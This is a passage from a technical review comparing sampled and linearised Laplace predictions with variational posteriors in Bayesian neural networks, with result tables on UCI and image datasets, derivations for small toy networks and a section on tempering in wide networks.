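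The best-known comparisons date from 2019 to 2024 and used networks far smaller than the transformers of 2026, so their results are not a forecast for language models. Even on one dataset of handwritten digits, the accuracy gap between sampled and linearised predictions ranged from under two percentage points to 78.

### Regression on standard and gap splits

Foong and colleagues used nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. Their networks had one or two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, and each sampled prediction used 100 weight samples. The table gives the average test NLL for the networks with one hidden layer. In regression the NLL can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.

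| Dataset | MAP, standard | Sampled, standard | Linearised, standard | MAP, gap | Sampled, gap | Linearised, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.69 | 2.85 | 2.57 | 2.90 | 3.03 | 2.79 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 3.53 |
| Energy | 1.12 | 2.77 | 0.82 | 104.53 | 14.08 | 6.49 |
| Kin8nm | −1.15 | −1.15 | −1.23 | −1.09 | −1.06 | −1.14 |
| Naval | −5.48 | −3.19 | −6.40 | 260.25 | −2.20 | 15.66 |
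| Power | 2.85 | 3.41 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 3.45 | 2.89 |
| Protein | 2.92 | 2.90 | 2.89 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Wine | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Yacht | 2.51 | 3.75 | 1.01 | 2.63 | 3.95 | 1.33 |

On the standard splits, where the test points are a random sample, linearised predictions had the lowest NLL on all nine datasets. Sampled predictions did worse than the MAP network on seven of them. The gap between sampled and linearised predictions ranged from 0.01 on protein to 3.21 on naval.

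This variation is more likely due to noise in the targets than to the amount of data. Naval has the largest gap despite having about 12,000 rows, while wine has a gap of 0.04 with about 1,600. If a Gaussian prediction has the right mean and the right noise variance, adding extra variance equal to the noise variance raises the NLL by only about 0.1, while adding a hundred times the noise variance raises it by 1.8. The same spread in the network's output therefore raises the NLL much more on a dataset that the network can fit precisely.

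Results are less consistent on the gap splits, which hold out the middle third of the data along one input. On energy and naval, the MAP network's predictions were wrong and overconfident, with NLLs above 100. Linearisation lowered the NLL, but on naval the sampled predictions were far better, at −2.20 against 15.66. Their error bars were wide everywhere, which had worsened their NLL by 3.21 on the standard split but helped on the gap split. This benefit did not hold with a second hidden layer, where the NLL on naval was 51.99 for sampled predictions and 20.76 for linearised ones.

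Foong and colleagues describe linearised Laplace as the only method that did well on the standard splits and avoided catastrophic results on the gap splits. That description is generous, because the method's NLL of 15.66 on a gap split is 22 worse than its score on the standard split. If the error bars were equally wide in both cases, the typical error in the gap was nearly seven predicted standard deviations.

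### Classification on small datasets

Immer and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison for classification in 2021, on eight UCI datasets. They used networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units and averaged over ten random splits. They chose the prior precision for each method on a validation set, so sampling and linearisation could use different values.

| Dataset | NLL, MAP | NLL, sampled | NLL, linearised | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, sampled | Accuracy, linearised |
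|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 88.4% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Cancer | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| Ionosphere | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 88.7% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Glass | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 68.4% | 45.9% | 67.8% |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 | 82.7% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.339 | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 97.4% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
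| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.482 | 0.241 | 91.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% |

Sampling had the highest NLL on every dataset. On the Australian credit, cancer and waveform data, it was as accurate as the other two methods, and only its predicted probabilities were worse. Its ECE on waveform was 0.233, compared with 0.049 for linearisation. On glass and vehicle, it also misclassified much more often.

Linearised predictions were much better than sampled ones here, but about as good overall as those of the MAP network. They were clearly better than the MAP network's on ionosphere and glass and clearly worse on digits and satellite, and the differences on the other four datasets were about the size of the standard errors. On digits, the linearised NLL was more than two and a half times that of the MAP network. The ECE was 0.141 and the accuracy was 96.4%, so if the model was underconfident throughout, its average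 confidence was about 82%. The same calculation for the sampled predictions gives about 45%. Linearisation removed most of the excess uncertainty on this dataset, but a substantial amount remained.

The gap between sampling and linearisation was smaller in shallower networks, as it had been on the banana dataset. With one hidden layer, the sampled NLL on digits fell to 0.671, while the linearised NLL barely changed, at 0.256. On vehicle, the sampled NLL was 0.795 and the linearised NLL was 0.451.

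### Image classifiers

On the image datasets, Immer and colleagues used KFAC covariances and two kinds of network per dataset. In the table, "mixed" means a network with three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, sampled | Accuracy, linearised | NLL, MAP | NLL, sampled | NLL, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 0.061 | 0.576 | 0.054 |
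| MNIST, mixed | 99.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 0.017 | 1.176 | 0.017 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 0.347 | 0.842 | 0.340 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mixed | 91.4% | 84.4% | 92.3% | 0.258 | 0.942 | 0.244 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 77.4% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 0.680 | 1.274 | 0.679 |
| CIFAR-10, fully convolutional | 80.9% | 21.7% | 81.4% | 0.605 | 2.114 | 0.601 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where sampling reduced the fully convolutional network's accuracy from 81% to 22%. Giving each of the ten classes 10% on every image would score an NLL of 2.30, so the sampled predictions contained almost no information. The mixed network lost only five points of accuracy on the same photographs. The fully convolutional network is deeper, with nine convolutional blocks. It also took a lot of computation to train, so Immer and colleagues tried only six prior precisions for it, compared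 with 16 for the other networks. The coarser search may have left the sampled predictive with a worse setting.

The failure can be almost invisible in accuracy. On MNIST with the mixed network, sampled predictions were 97.8% accurate, but their NLL was 1.176, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.31 for the true digit. The typical probability under the MAP network was 0.98.

Sampled predictions were sometimes better with a cruder covariance. On both MNIST networks and both Fashion-MNIST networks, sampling from a diagonal posterior gave a lower NLL than sampling from the KFAC posterior. With the fully connected network on MNIST, for example, the NLL was 0.369 for the diagonal posterior and 0.576 for KFAC. The diagonal Gaussian for $f=w_1w_2$ behaved the same way. Linearised predictions, however, had a higher NLL with the diagonal covariance on all six networks. On the fully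 convolutional network, the NLL rose from 0.601 to 0.968 while accuracy stayed at 80%.

Roy and colleagues reported a much larger gap in 2024. They used the leading eigenvectors of the GGN matrix instead of KFAC and made each prediction from 20 draws.

| Dataset | Accuracy, MAP | Accuracy, sampled | Accuracy, linearised | NLL, MAP | NLL, sampled | NLL, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 14.6% | 92.6% | 0.042 | 3.812 | 0.306 |
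| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% | 0.279 | 4.507 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% | 0.333 | 0.997 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, sampled predictions were no better than random guessing, and their NLL was nearly twice that of a uniform prediction. Sampling did less badly on CIFAR-10, where the prior precision was large.

Linearised Laplace was less accurate than the MAP network on all three datasets, whereas Immer and colleagues had found it equal or slightly better. One reason may be the prior precision, which Roy and colleagues tuned for sampled Laplace and reused for linearised Laplace to keep the comparison as close as possible. This choice favoured sampling, so it strengthens the evidence that sampling performs worse than linearisation, but it also means that linearisation could do better than these figures show. The mean logits under linearisation are the same as the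 MAP network's logits, so the drop in accuracy must come from the spread of the logits, the noise from using 20 draws, or both.

Roy and colleagues report a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 for sampling (0.221) than for linearisation (0.337). The linearised predictions had an average confidence of 95.1% and an accuracy of 86.3%, so overconfidence outweighed underconfidence by 0.088. Underconfidence can contribute at most 0.049, the average distance from full confidence, so an ECE weighted by bin size can't exceed 0.19 (0.088 + 2 × 0.049). Roy and colleagues must have computed their ECE differently, and it isn't comparable with the values from other experiments.

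The accuracy gap on MNIST depends heavily on the set-up. It was 1.7 percentage points in one experiment by Immer and colleagues, 5.5 in another, and 78 for Roy and colleagues. The experiments used different networks, covariance approximations and tuning, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

### How dampening rescued some sampled predictions

Ritter, Botev and Barber had sampled from a KFAC posterior in 2018 without a collapse of this kind. Immer and colleagues traced this to a step called dampening. KFAC writes the curvature of one layer as a Kronecker product, $Q\otimes W$, and the prior adds $\delta I$. The sum is generally not a Kronecker product, so Ritter and colleagues replaced it with one:

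$$(Q+\sqrt\delta I)\otimes(W+\sqrt\delta I)=Q\otimes W+\delta I+\sqrt\delta\,\bigl(Q\otimes I+I\otimes W\bigr)$$

The last term has no counterpart in the original posterior precision. It can only increase the precision, so it narrows the Gaussian.

Dampening changes the precision of a direction with eigenvalue $q$ in $Q$ and $w$ in $W$ from $qw+\delta$ to $(q+\sqrt\delta)(w+\sqrt\delta)$. With $\delta=1$, the precision rises from 10,001 to 10,201 if $q$ and $w$ are both 100, and from 1 to 101 if $q=100$ and $w=0$. It stays the same if both are zero. Dampening therefore has little effect on well-constrained directions, but it can sharply narrow the posterior along a direction that only the prior had constrained.

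Dampening raised the sampled accuracy of the fully convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 21.7% to 80.8%, and that of the mixed network on Fashion-MNIST from 84.4% to 91.2%. The fully connected networks gained much less. On MNIST, their accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, still five percentage points below the MAP network.

On CIFAR-10, the damped sampled predictions had lower NLL and ECE than linearised predictions from the undamped posterior. The fully convolutional network had an NLL of 0.588 and an ECE of 0.052 when sampled, compared with 0.601 and 0.084 when linearised. The mixed network had 0.661 and 0.012 when sampled, compared with 0.679 and 0.043 when linearised. Immer and colleagues also linearised the network under the damped posterior, so that both predictions again used the same Gaussian. Sampling still had lower NLL and ECE on both networks, though linearisation had higher accuracy.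 Linearisation therefore doesn't always do better when the Gaussian is the same.

The mixed network's result may have arisen because linearisation barely changed its predictions. The linearised predictions had almost the same NLL and ECE as those of the MAP network, so the extra spread from sampling may have corrected some overconfidence that linearisation left.

A linearised prediction with a better covariance removed most of sampling's advantage. With the Gaussian process form, Immer and colleagues got an NLL of 0.555 and an ECE of 0.017 on the fully convolutional network, better than damped sampling. On the mixed network, the two methods performed equally well. They attribute the improvement to covariances that KFAC discards. But they also used validation data to choose a scale factor for this version's prior precision, which gave it an extra way to adjust the width of its error bars.

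Immer and colleagues regard dampening as an ad hoc distortion of the posterior. They also show that it is not needed computationally, because the eigenvectors of $Q$ and $W$ give the undamped precision with almost the same amount of computation.

### How much depends on the width of the Gaussian

Sampled and linearised predictions both approach the MAP network's output as the Gaussian shrinks, so any comparison depends on how its width was chosen. In the two-weight network $f=w_1w_2$, cutting the GGN Gaussian's standard deviations to a fifth raises the sampled mean from 0.49 to 0.97, close to the MAP network's 0.99. The sampled output then has a standard deviation of 0.035 and the linearised one 0.02, while the exact posterior's is 0.10, so both predictions have good means but far too little uncertainty. Roy and colleagues similarly object that large prior precisions shrink the predictive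 uncertainty to almost zero.

In their UCI experiments, Immer and colleagues swept the prior precision and found linearisation better than sampling at every setting, so a poor choice of prior precision does not explain sampling's worse results. However, they retrained the network for each value, because the MAP estimate depends on the prior. A large prior precision therefore narrowed the Gaussian and also held the trained weights closer to zero. The sweep did not include a narrow Gaussian around a weakly regularised network, which may suit sampling best. One could test this by keeping the trained network and changing only the Gaussian's width, but Immer and colleagues object that this makes the MAP estimate invalid.

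Foong and colleagues searched a much smaller range, considering only prior standard deviations of 1 and 2 for the Laplace methods. Some of the large gaps in their regression results might have been smaller with a narrower prior.

Linearised predictions can also need tuning. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) scaled the standard deviation of the linearised output while keeping its mean and the observation noise fixed. Over 100 regression fits, reducing the standard deviation to one fifth of its original value lowered the average NLL from 0.391 to 0.057. This improvement exceeds the gap between sampling and linearisation on five of the nine datasets in the standard splits of Foong and colleagues. Tuning the width for only one of the two methods could therefore create or reverse a typical gap between them.

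In the same experiments, computing the linearised NLL from 200 draws instead of with the exact formula raised it from 0.391 to 0.405, which gives a rough estimate of the contribution of Monte Carlo noise. This increase of 0.014 is small compared with most of the gaps above, although it would be larger with the 20 draws that Roy and colleagues used.

In their 2026 tensor network comparison, Saiapin and Batselier varied the Gaussian's width by discarding directions of low curvature, using seven cut-offs between $10^{-5}$ and 100. Linearisation beat sampling, but linearised predictions generally improved on most of the datasets as the cut-off rose. They infer that directions with very small curvature had added too much variance. Linearisation reduces the harm from an overly wide Gaussian, but it didn't remove that harm in these models.

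Leaving weights out of the Gaussian also narrows the predictions. In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) proved that a linearised prediction based on a subset of the weights never has a larger variance than one based on all of them. Their proof uses an idealised variance averaged over inputs. In the experiments by Roy and colleagues, a Laplace posterior over the last layer had an NLL of 0.047 on MNIST, compared with 0.042 for the MAP network. On CIFAR-10, they included only the last 1,000 weights and got 0.343, compared with 0.333 for the MAP network. These scores are evidence that a Gaussian over a few late weights raises the NLL only slightly, but they don't show how well sampling the whole network works.

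### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model can be badly underconfident and still be good at spotting out-of-distribution inputs. Immer and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, used handwritten digits as the out-of-distribution images, and scored each image by the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, which is highest when the classes are equally likely. With the mixed network, the AUROC was 0.864 for MAP, 0.945 for sampling and 0.955 for linearisation. Sampling had lost seven points of accuracy and had an ECE of 0.411, but it ranked the images almost as well as linearisation did.

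With the fully connected network, sampling scored slightly higher, at 0.919 against 0.907, though the difference is within the error bars. Damped sampling reached 0.949. Sampling beat MAP with both networks on Fashion-MNIST and with the fully connected network on MNIST, although Immer and colleagues write that it consistently performed worst at this task.

The AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay level or even improve if sampling raises the entropy of ordinary images but raises that of unfamiliar images more. The ranking becomes unreliable when the predictions lose most of their information. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the fully convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.689 when sampled and 0.843 when linearised. The mixed network kept most of its accuracy under sampling, but its AUROC fell to 0.548, compared with 0.809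 for both linearisation and the MAP network, so we can't judge the ranking from accuracy alone.

Roy and colleagues found that sampling performed close to chance in all their tests with networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. With sampling, their MNIST network had an average confidence of 59% on digits and 58% on clothing, so its uncertainty was almost no help in telling the two apart. Linearisation had an AUROC of 0.76 on that pair. The MAP network did better, at 0.91, which again may reflect a prior precision chosen for sampling.

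A network can have a high AUROC and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. The mixed Fashion-MNIST network had an accuracy of 84.4% and an ECE of 0.411, so if it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence on ordinary test images was about 43%. An alarm set to go off below 50% confidence would then go off for many of those images. Because the scores rank inputs well, a user could still choose a threshold from the scores of known inputs, but couldn't read the scores as probabilities.

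## Does the same gap appear with variational posteriors?

The gap is usually much smaller, because variational training evaluates sampled weights in the original network and penalises a Gaussian whose samples predict badly. The gap returns if the variational method linearises the network during training. Mean-field posteriors also have a weakness that neither sampled nor linearised prediction can fix.

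### How the objective limits the width

The network $f=w_1w_2$, with one observation $y=1$, noise variance 0.01 and standard normal priors, shows the effect in numbers. Up to a constant, the expected log-likelihood under a Gaussian $q$ is

$$-\frac{1}{0.02}\Bigl[(1-\mathbb{E}_q f)^2+\text{Var}_q f\Bigr]$$

Sampling can harm predictions in two ways, by shifting the mean and by inflating the variance, and the bracket has a term for each. The Laplace-GGN Gaussian loses 38 according to this expression, while the best full-covariance Gaussian loses only 0.7. The variational rows below come from setting the derivatives of the evidence lower bound to zero.

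| Gaussian over the weights | Variance along $(1,-1)$ | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation | Linearised mean | Linearised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-GGN | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Variational, full covariance | 0.088 | 0.985 | 0.12 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| Variational, mean-field | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The exact posterior has a mean of 0.986 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so sampling works well with both variational Gaussians. It works because the Gaussians are too narrow. Among positive weights, the exact posterior has a variance of about 0.43 along $(1,-1)$, roughly five times that of the full-covariance Gaussian.

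Linearising the full-covariance Gaussian after training makes its predictive mean less accurate. Training moved the centre outwards, to weights whose product is 1.03, because the network's curvature pulls the sampled average down to 0.985. Linearisation removes the curvature but keeps the outward shift. The resulting error of 0.04 is less than half a standard deviation, so it does little harm here, but the sampled mean is now more accurate than the linearised one, which reverses the usual ranking.

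### Variational methods that use the GGN matrix

At the best variational Gaussian, the precision equals the curvature of the negative log posterior averaged over the Gaussian, whereas the Laplace approximation takes that curvature at a single point. Many variational algorithms replace the curvature with the GGN matrix and approach the solution in steps:

$$\Sigma_{t+1}^{-1}=(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma_t^{-1}+\gamma\Bigl(\delta I+\sum_{n=1}^N\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S J_s(x_n)^\top\Lambda_{n,s}\,J_s(x_n)\Bigr)$$

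Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $s$ indexes the $S$ weight settings drawn from the current Gaussian. A similar step updates the mean. Immer's thesis compares three algorithms of this form, which differ in whether they sample before linearising, after linearising, or not at all.

| Algorithm | Outputs come from | Jacobians taken at |
|---|---|---|
| VOGGN (variational online generalised Gauss-Newton) | The original network at each sampled setting | Each sampled setting |
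| LGVA (linearised Gaussian variational approximation) | The linearised network at each sampled setting | The current mean |
| OGGN (online generalised Gauss-Newton) | The original network at the current mean | The current mean |

Khan and colleagues introduced VOGGN and OGGN in 2019. Immer added LGVA, which needs only one Jacobian per input, however many samples it draws. The thesis proves that each step of all three algorithms is an exact Bayesian linear regression whose prior blends the original prior with the current Gaussian. For VOGGN, this regression contains $S$ versions of each training point, each with its own features.

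Immer derives a prediction rule from the order of operations. VOGGN samples original networks during training, so sampling them again at test time should work. LGVA samples only linearised networks, and OGGN is a cruder version of LGVA, so both should use the GLM predictive.

The two-weight network supports the same rule for a different reason. Its Jacobian is $(w_2,w_1)$, which has no component along $(1,-1)$ when the weights are equal. LGVA and OGGN evaluate the Jacobian at equal weights, so they keep the prior's variance of 1 in that direction. VOGGN evaluates it at sampled weights such as $(1.3,0.7)$, where that component is nonzero. If $v$ is the variance along $(1,-1)$, averaging over the samples gives a precision of $1+100v$ in that direction. Solving $v=1/(1+100v)$ gives $v=0.095$, and sampled predictions from the resulting Gaussian have a mean of 0.985 and a standard deviation of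 0.12. VOGGN therefore finds almost the same Gaussian as full variational inference, even though it also drops the second derivatives.

With Gaussian noise, $\Lambda$ is constant, and the linearised network's residual, averaged over the samples, equals the residual at the mean. LGVA therefore converges to a Laplace-GGN posterior, apart from sampling noise, and has the same excess width.

### Three predictives on two toy problems

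Immer tested the rule on a one-dimensional regression dataset with a gap and on "two moons", a two-dimensional problem with two interlocking classes. Each dataset had 150 training points. The tanh networks had five layers with 25 units per hidden layer, or about 2,700 weights, and each sampled or GLM prediction used 1,000 draws. Immer plotted the results without giving scores, so the table summarises Immer's descriptions of them.

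| Posterior | Sampled, regression | Sampled, classification | GLM, both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-GGN | Inaccurate mean, variance far too high | Uniform, no decision boundary | Good |
| OGGN | Inaccurate mean, variance far too high | Some signs of a boundary | Good |
| LGVA | Inaccurate mean, variance too high | Some signs of a boundary | Good |
| VOGGN | Reasonable, similar to GLM | Good | Good |

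The caption of the regression plot says that sampling from LGVA can still give reasonable predictions, a more favourable view than the main text's. The equivalence between LGVA and the Laplace approximation under Gaussian noise supports the main text's view.

The BLR predictive, which also replaces the likelihood with a Gaussian, is identical to the GLM predictive in regression, so it did well with all four posteriors. For classification, Immer plots only its label noise and model uncertainty. The label noise is highest at the decision boundary. The model uncertainty is low where data support the boundary and grows away from the data, but it can be low again in empty regions far from the boundary. The thesis shows no class predictions from the BLR predictive, so only theory supports ranking it below the GLM predictive in classification.

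The set-up may have favoured the GLM predictive. Immer chose the prior precision and noise variance by maximising the linearised model's approximate marginal likelihood, then used the same values for every algorithm and predictive. A larger prior precision might have helped sampling. But VOGGN performed well with the same values, so they alone did not make sampling fail.

The plots also count against the view that a mismatch between inference and prediction makes predictions worse. VOGGN never infers a posterior for a single linearised network, yet predicting with one worked about as well as sampling. The null-space explanation fits better. With 150 training outputs and 2,676 weights, a single set of Jacobians leaves at least 2,526 directions unconstrained in the regression problem. VOGGN's Jacobians change from sample to sample, so together they can constrain many more directions than a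 single set can.

### Variational inference inside the linearised model

Immer and colleagues used variational inference for refinement on their UCI classification datasets. Refinement follows ordinary training and completes the inference in the linearised model. Training and prediction use the same linearised network, so no mismatch arises. The table gives the NLL for networks with two hidden layers, except in the last column.

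| Dataset | Linearised, Laplace | Linearised, refined | Linearised, refined diagonal | Mean-field | Mean-field, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Cancer | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Glass | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Vehicle | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.504 | 0.394 |
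| Waveform | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.364 | 0.393 | 0.360 |
| Digits | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.219 | 0.137 |
| Satellite | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.248 | 0.307 | 0.274 |

Refinement helped most on digits, where the NLL fell from 0.250 to 0.150 and the ECE from 0.141 to 0.054. Accuracy barely changed, so the gain came mainly from better probabilities. The MAP network still had a lower NLL, at 0.094. On ionosphere and glass, the two datasets with the fewest examples, refinement with a full covariance raised the NLL, though its standard errors were large.

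Immer and colleagues attribute the greater confidence of refined posteriors to variational inference's tendency to settle on one mode, which narrows the Gaussian. A more specific reason may be that variational inference averages the curvature $\Lambda$ over the Gaussian. A training point with a logit of 5 has $\Lambda=0.007$ and hardly narrows the Laplace posterior. If the logit's standard deviation is also 5, the average is about 0.05, seven times as large, so confidently classified points like this one constrain the weights more in variational inference. The Laplace Gaussian can therefore be too wide even for the linearised network, which helps to explain why linearised predictions on digits were underconfident.

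Refinement also moves the mean of the Gaussian, and the published scores don't separate this effect from the change in width.

On the two-dimensional banana dataset, the diagonal Laplace posterior was underconfident and the refined diagonal posterior was overconfident. Immer and colleagues found that neither meaningfully separated label noise from model uncertainty.

### How mean-field posteriors score

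The mean-field columns come from sampling the original network. With two hidden layers, the mean-field posterior had a lower NLL than sampled Laplace on all eight datasets (0.219 compared with 0.875 on digits, for example). The two methods differ in the covariance structure and centre of the Gaussian as well as in the training objective, but the result is consistent with the prediction that training on sampled weights limits the damage.

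Mean-field inference can still underfit. With two hidden layers, its NLL was never better than the MAP network's, and its accuracy on glass was 53.4%, compared with 68.4% for MAP. With one hidden layer, it did much better and beat the MAP network on cancer, ionosphere and vehicle. Immer and colleagues blame the underfitting on the KL penalty, which grows with the number of weights relative to the amount of data. On the banana dataset, they had to cut a network with three hidden layers from 50 units per layer to five before mean-field inference fit the data.

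The regression results of Foong and colleagues follow the same order. On the standard splits, with single-hidden-layer tanh networks, mean-field inference had a lower NLL than sampled Laplace on seven of nine datasets. Linearised Laplace equalled or beat mean-field inference on all nine.

Giving the variational Gaussian a full covariance made the scores worse on all of those datasets, even though the full-covariance family includes every mean-field Gaussian. Foong and colleagues suspect that the optimiser failed to find a good solution. On the naval gap split, however, the full-covariance posterior had an NLL of −2.18, while the mean-field posterior had an NLL of 385.

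### Why independent weights cannot compensate for one another

Foong and colleagues explain mean-field's overconfidence in gaps with a network that has two ReLU units:

$$y(x)=W_1\,\text{ReLU}(U_1x+v_1)+W_2\,\text{ReLU}(U_2x+v_2)+b$$

Suppose the data lie in two clusters, at $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all the multiplying weights are positive. Each unit adds a kink to the function at $-v_i/U_i$. The kinks can be anywhere between the clusters without spoiling the fit, so a good posterior should be uncertain about their positions.

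To the right of both kinks, both units are switched on, so fitting the answer $y_2$ at $x_2$ requires

$$b+\sum_{i=1}^{2}W_i\,(U_i\,x_2+v_i)\;\approx\;y_2$$

Raising $v_2$ by 0.3 moves the second kink and raises the prediction at $x_2$ by $0.3\,W_2$. Another weight has to change to cancel this. For example, $v_1$ could fall by $0.3\,W_2/W_1$. In a mean-field posterior, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, so the two changes cannot be coordinated. The result is either a poor fit at $x_2$ or a narrow distribution for $v_2$, and narrow distributions increase the KL penalty. In practice, mean-field training often switches off many hidden units, so that only a few weights need narrow distributions.

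### A proof that the variance is convex

For one class of networks, Foong and colleagues prove that mean-field uncertainty can never be higher in a gap than at both edges. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fix its input weights, and give its output weights independent distributions of any shape. The output is $y(x)=\sum_iW_i\,\text{ReLU}(a_i)+b$, where $a_i=u_i^\top x+v_i$ is linear in the input. Independence removes every covariance, so the variances add:

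$$\text{Var}[y(x)]=\sum_i\text{Var}[W_i]\,\text{ReLU}(a_i)^2+\text{Var}[b]$$

The function $\text{ReLU}(a)^2$ is zero for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$, so it is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. It stays convex when $a$ is a linear function of $x$. Multiplying convex functions by non-negative variances and adding them gives another convex function, so the output variance is convex in $x$. Between any two inputs, it therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

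This restriction does not apply when the output weights are correlated. Suppose that the hidden units are $\text{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and that their output weights have variances 1 and 4. If the weights are independent, the output variance at $x=-1$, 0 and 1 is 0, 1 and 8. If the weights have the same variances but a covariance of −2, the output variance is 0, 1 and 0. The uncertainty now peaks at $x=0$ because the two units' random contributions to the output cancel at $x=1$.

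Foong and colleagues confirmed the contrast on a one-dimensional dataset with a gap. One ReLU network had a mean-field posterior over only its output weights, and another had a mean-field posterior over all its weights. Both produced convex variances, although the proof does not cover the second. They then fixed the input weights by maximum likelihood and used Bayesian linear regression with a full covariance for the output weights. This network's uncertainty rose in the gap, so fixing the input weights does not by itself prevent such a rise. The proof does not extend to tanh units, whose square is not convex, or to deeper networks.

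Linearisation cannot help with this problem, because the output is already linear in the uncertain weights. The missing covariances are a defect of the posterior. Projection-based variational methods address a different part of the posterior by restricting the directions in which the weights can vary.

### Propagating uncertainty without sampling

Some methods avoid drawing weights by passing means and covariances through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, they treat the inputs to the activation functions as Gaussian, compute the mean and covariance of the outputs, and pass on a Gaussian with those values. This is called moment matching. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean output has an exact formula:

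$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(X)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s)+s\,\varphi(\mu/s)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of a standard normal variable. With $\mu=-1$ and $s=1$, the output has mean 0.08 and standard deviation 0.26. Linearising the unit at its mean input gives zero for both, because the unit is switched off there.

Kuang and Lin derive exact means and covariances for ReLU and four other activation functions, including the covariances between different units that earlier methods ignored or approximated. They also prove that for smooth activations, halving the standard deviation of the input generally divides the error of linearisation by four and that of moment matching by about sixteen, once the uncertainty is small enough.

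The experiments tested moment matching on variational networks with one hidden layer, trained on eleven regression datasets. The target was the network's own sampled prediction, computed with many draws. On the two highlighted datasets, moment matching came closer to this target than an earlier series-expansion method, even when that method used five terms. It was not exact, because a random weight multiplied by a random activation is not Gaussian. It also does not yet apply to the softmax, which limits its use for classification.

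These scores measure how closely a method matches the sampled predictive, so an accurate propagation method would reproduce the bad predictions of a Laplace-GGN Gaussian, but without the Monte Carlo noise.

Layer-by-layer methods can use linearisation too. Kuang and Lin place *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson, Solin and Trapp, ICLR 2025) among the methods that linearise activations and ignore covariances between units. If weights in different layers are independent, linearising only the activations gives the same mean as linearising the whole network in its weights, but the variances can differ. When an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain activation, the exact variance of the product includes the product of their variances, which linearisation in the weights drops. A layer-by-layer method can keep this term, so its error bars can lie between those of the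 linearised and sampled predictives.

### Wide networks and tempering

Training on sampled weights does not prevent underfitting in very wide networks. Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for activations such as tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The posterior then ignores the data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied this collapse in a network simple enough to solve:

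$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^M b_m\,a_m^\top x,\qquad a_m\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I/d),\quad b_m\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1/M)$$

The network has $M$ hidden units and $d$ inputs. It is linear in $x$ but not in the weights, because each $b_m$ multiplies an $a_m$.

The collapse follows from comparing the KL penalty with the improvement in fit. Let one unit have mean weights $\mu_b$ and $\mu_a$, so that it contributes $w=\mu_b\mu_a$ to the slope of the mean prediction. The KL penalty for these means is

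$$\tfrac12\bigl(M\mu_b^2+d\,\|\mu_a\|^2\bigr)\;\ge\;\sqrt{Md}\;\|w\|$$

For suitably scaled inputs, the improvement in fit is at most $\alpha\|R\|\|w\|$, where $R$ is the least-squares slope and $\alpha$ is the number of observations divided by the noise variance. Once $M$ exceeds $\alpha^2\|R\|^2/d$, the penalty outweighs the improvement for every $w$, and the best mean prediction is zero. With 100 observations, a noise variance of 1, five inputs and a slope of length 1, the threshold is 2,000 hidden units.

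Tempering reduces the penalty by raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ with $T<1$, which is equivalent to multiplying the KL term by $T$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa let $T=\tau/M^c$ and worked out what the predictions converge to as the width grows.

| How fast $T$ falls | Mean prediction | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| $c<\tfrac12$ | Prior value, zero | Prior value |
| $c=\tfrac12$ | Leaves zero if $\tau$ is small enough | Prior value |
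| $\tfrac12<c<1$ | Least-squares prediction | Prior value |
| $c=1$ | Least-squares prediction | Correct for a suitable $\tau$ |
| $c>1$ | Least-squares prediction | Zero |

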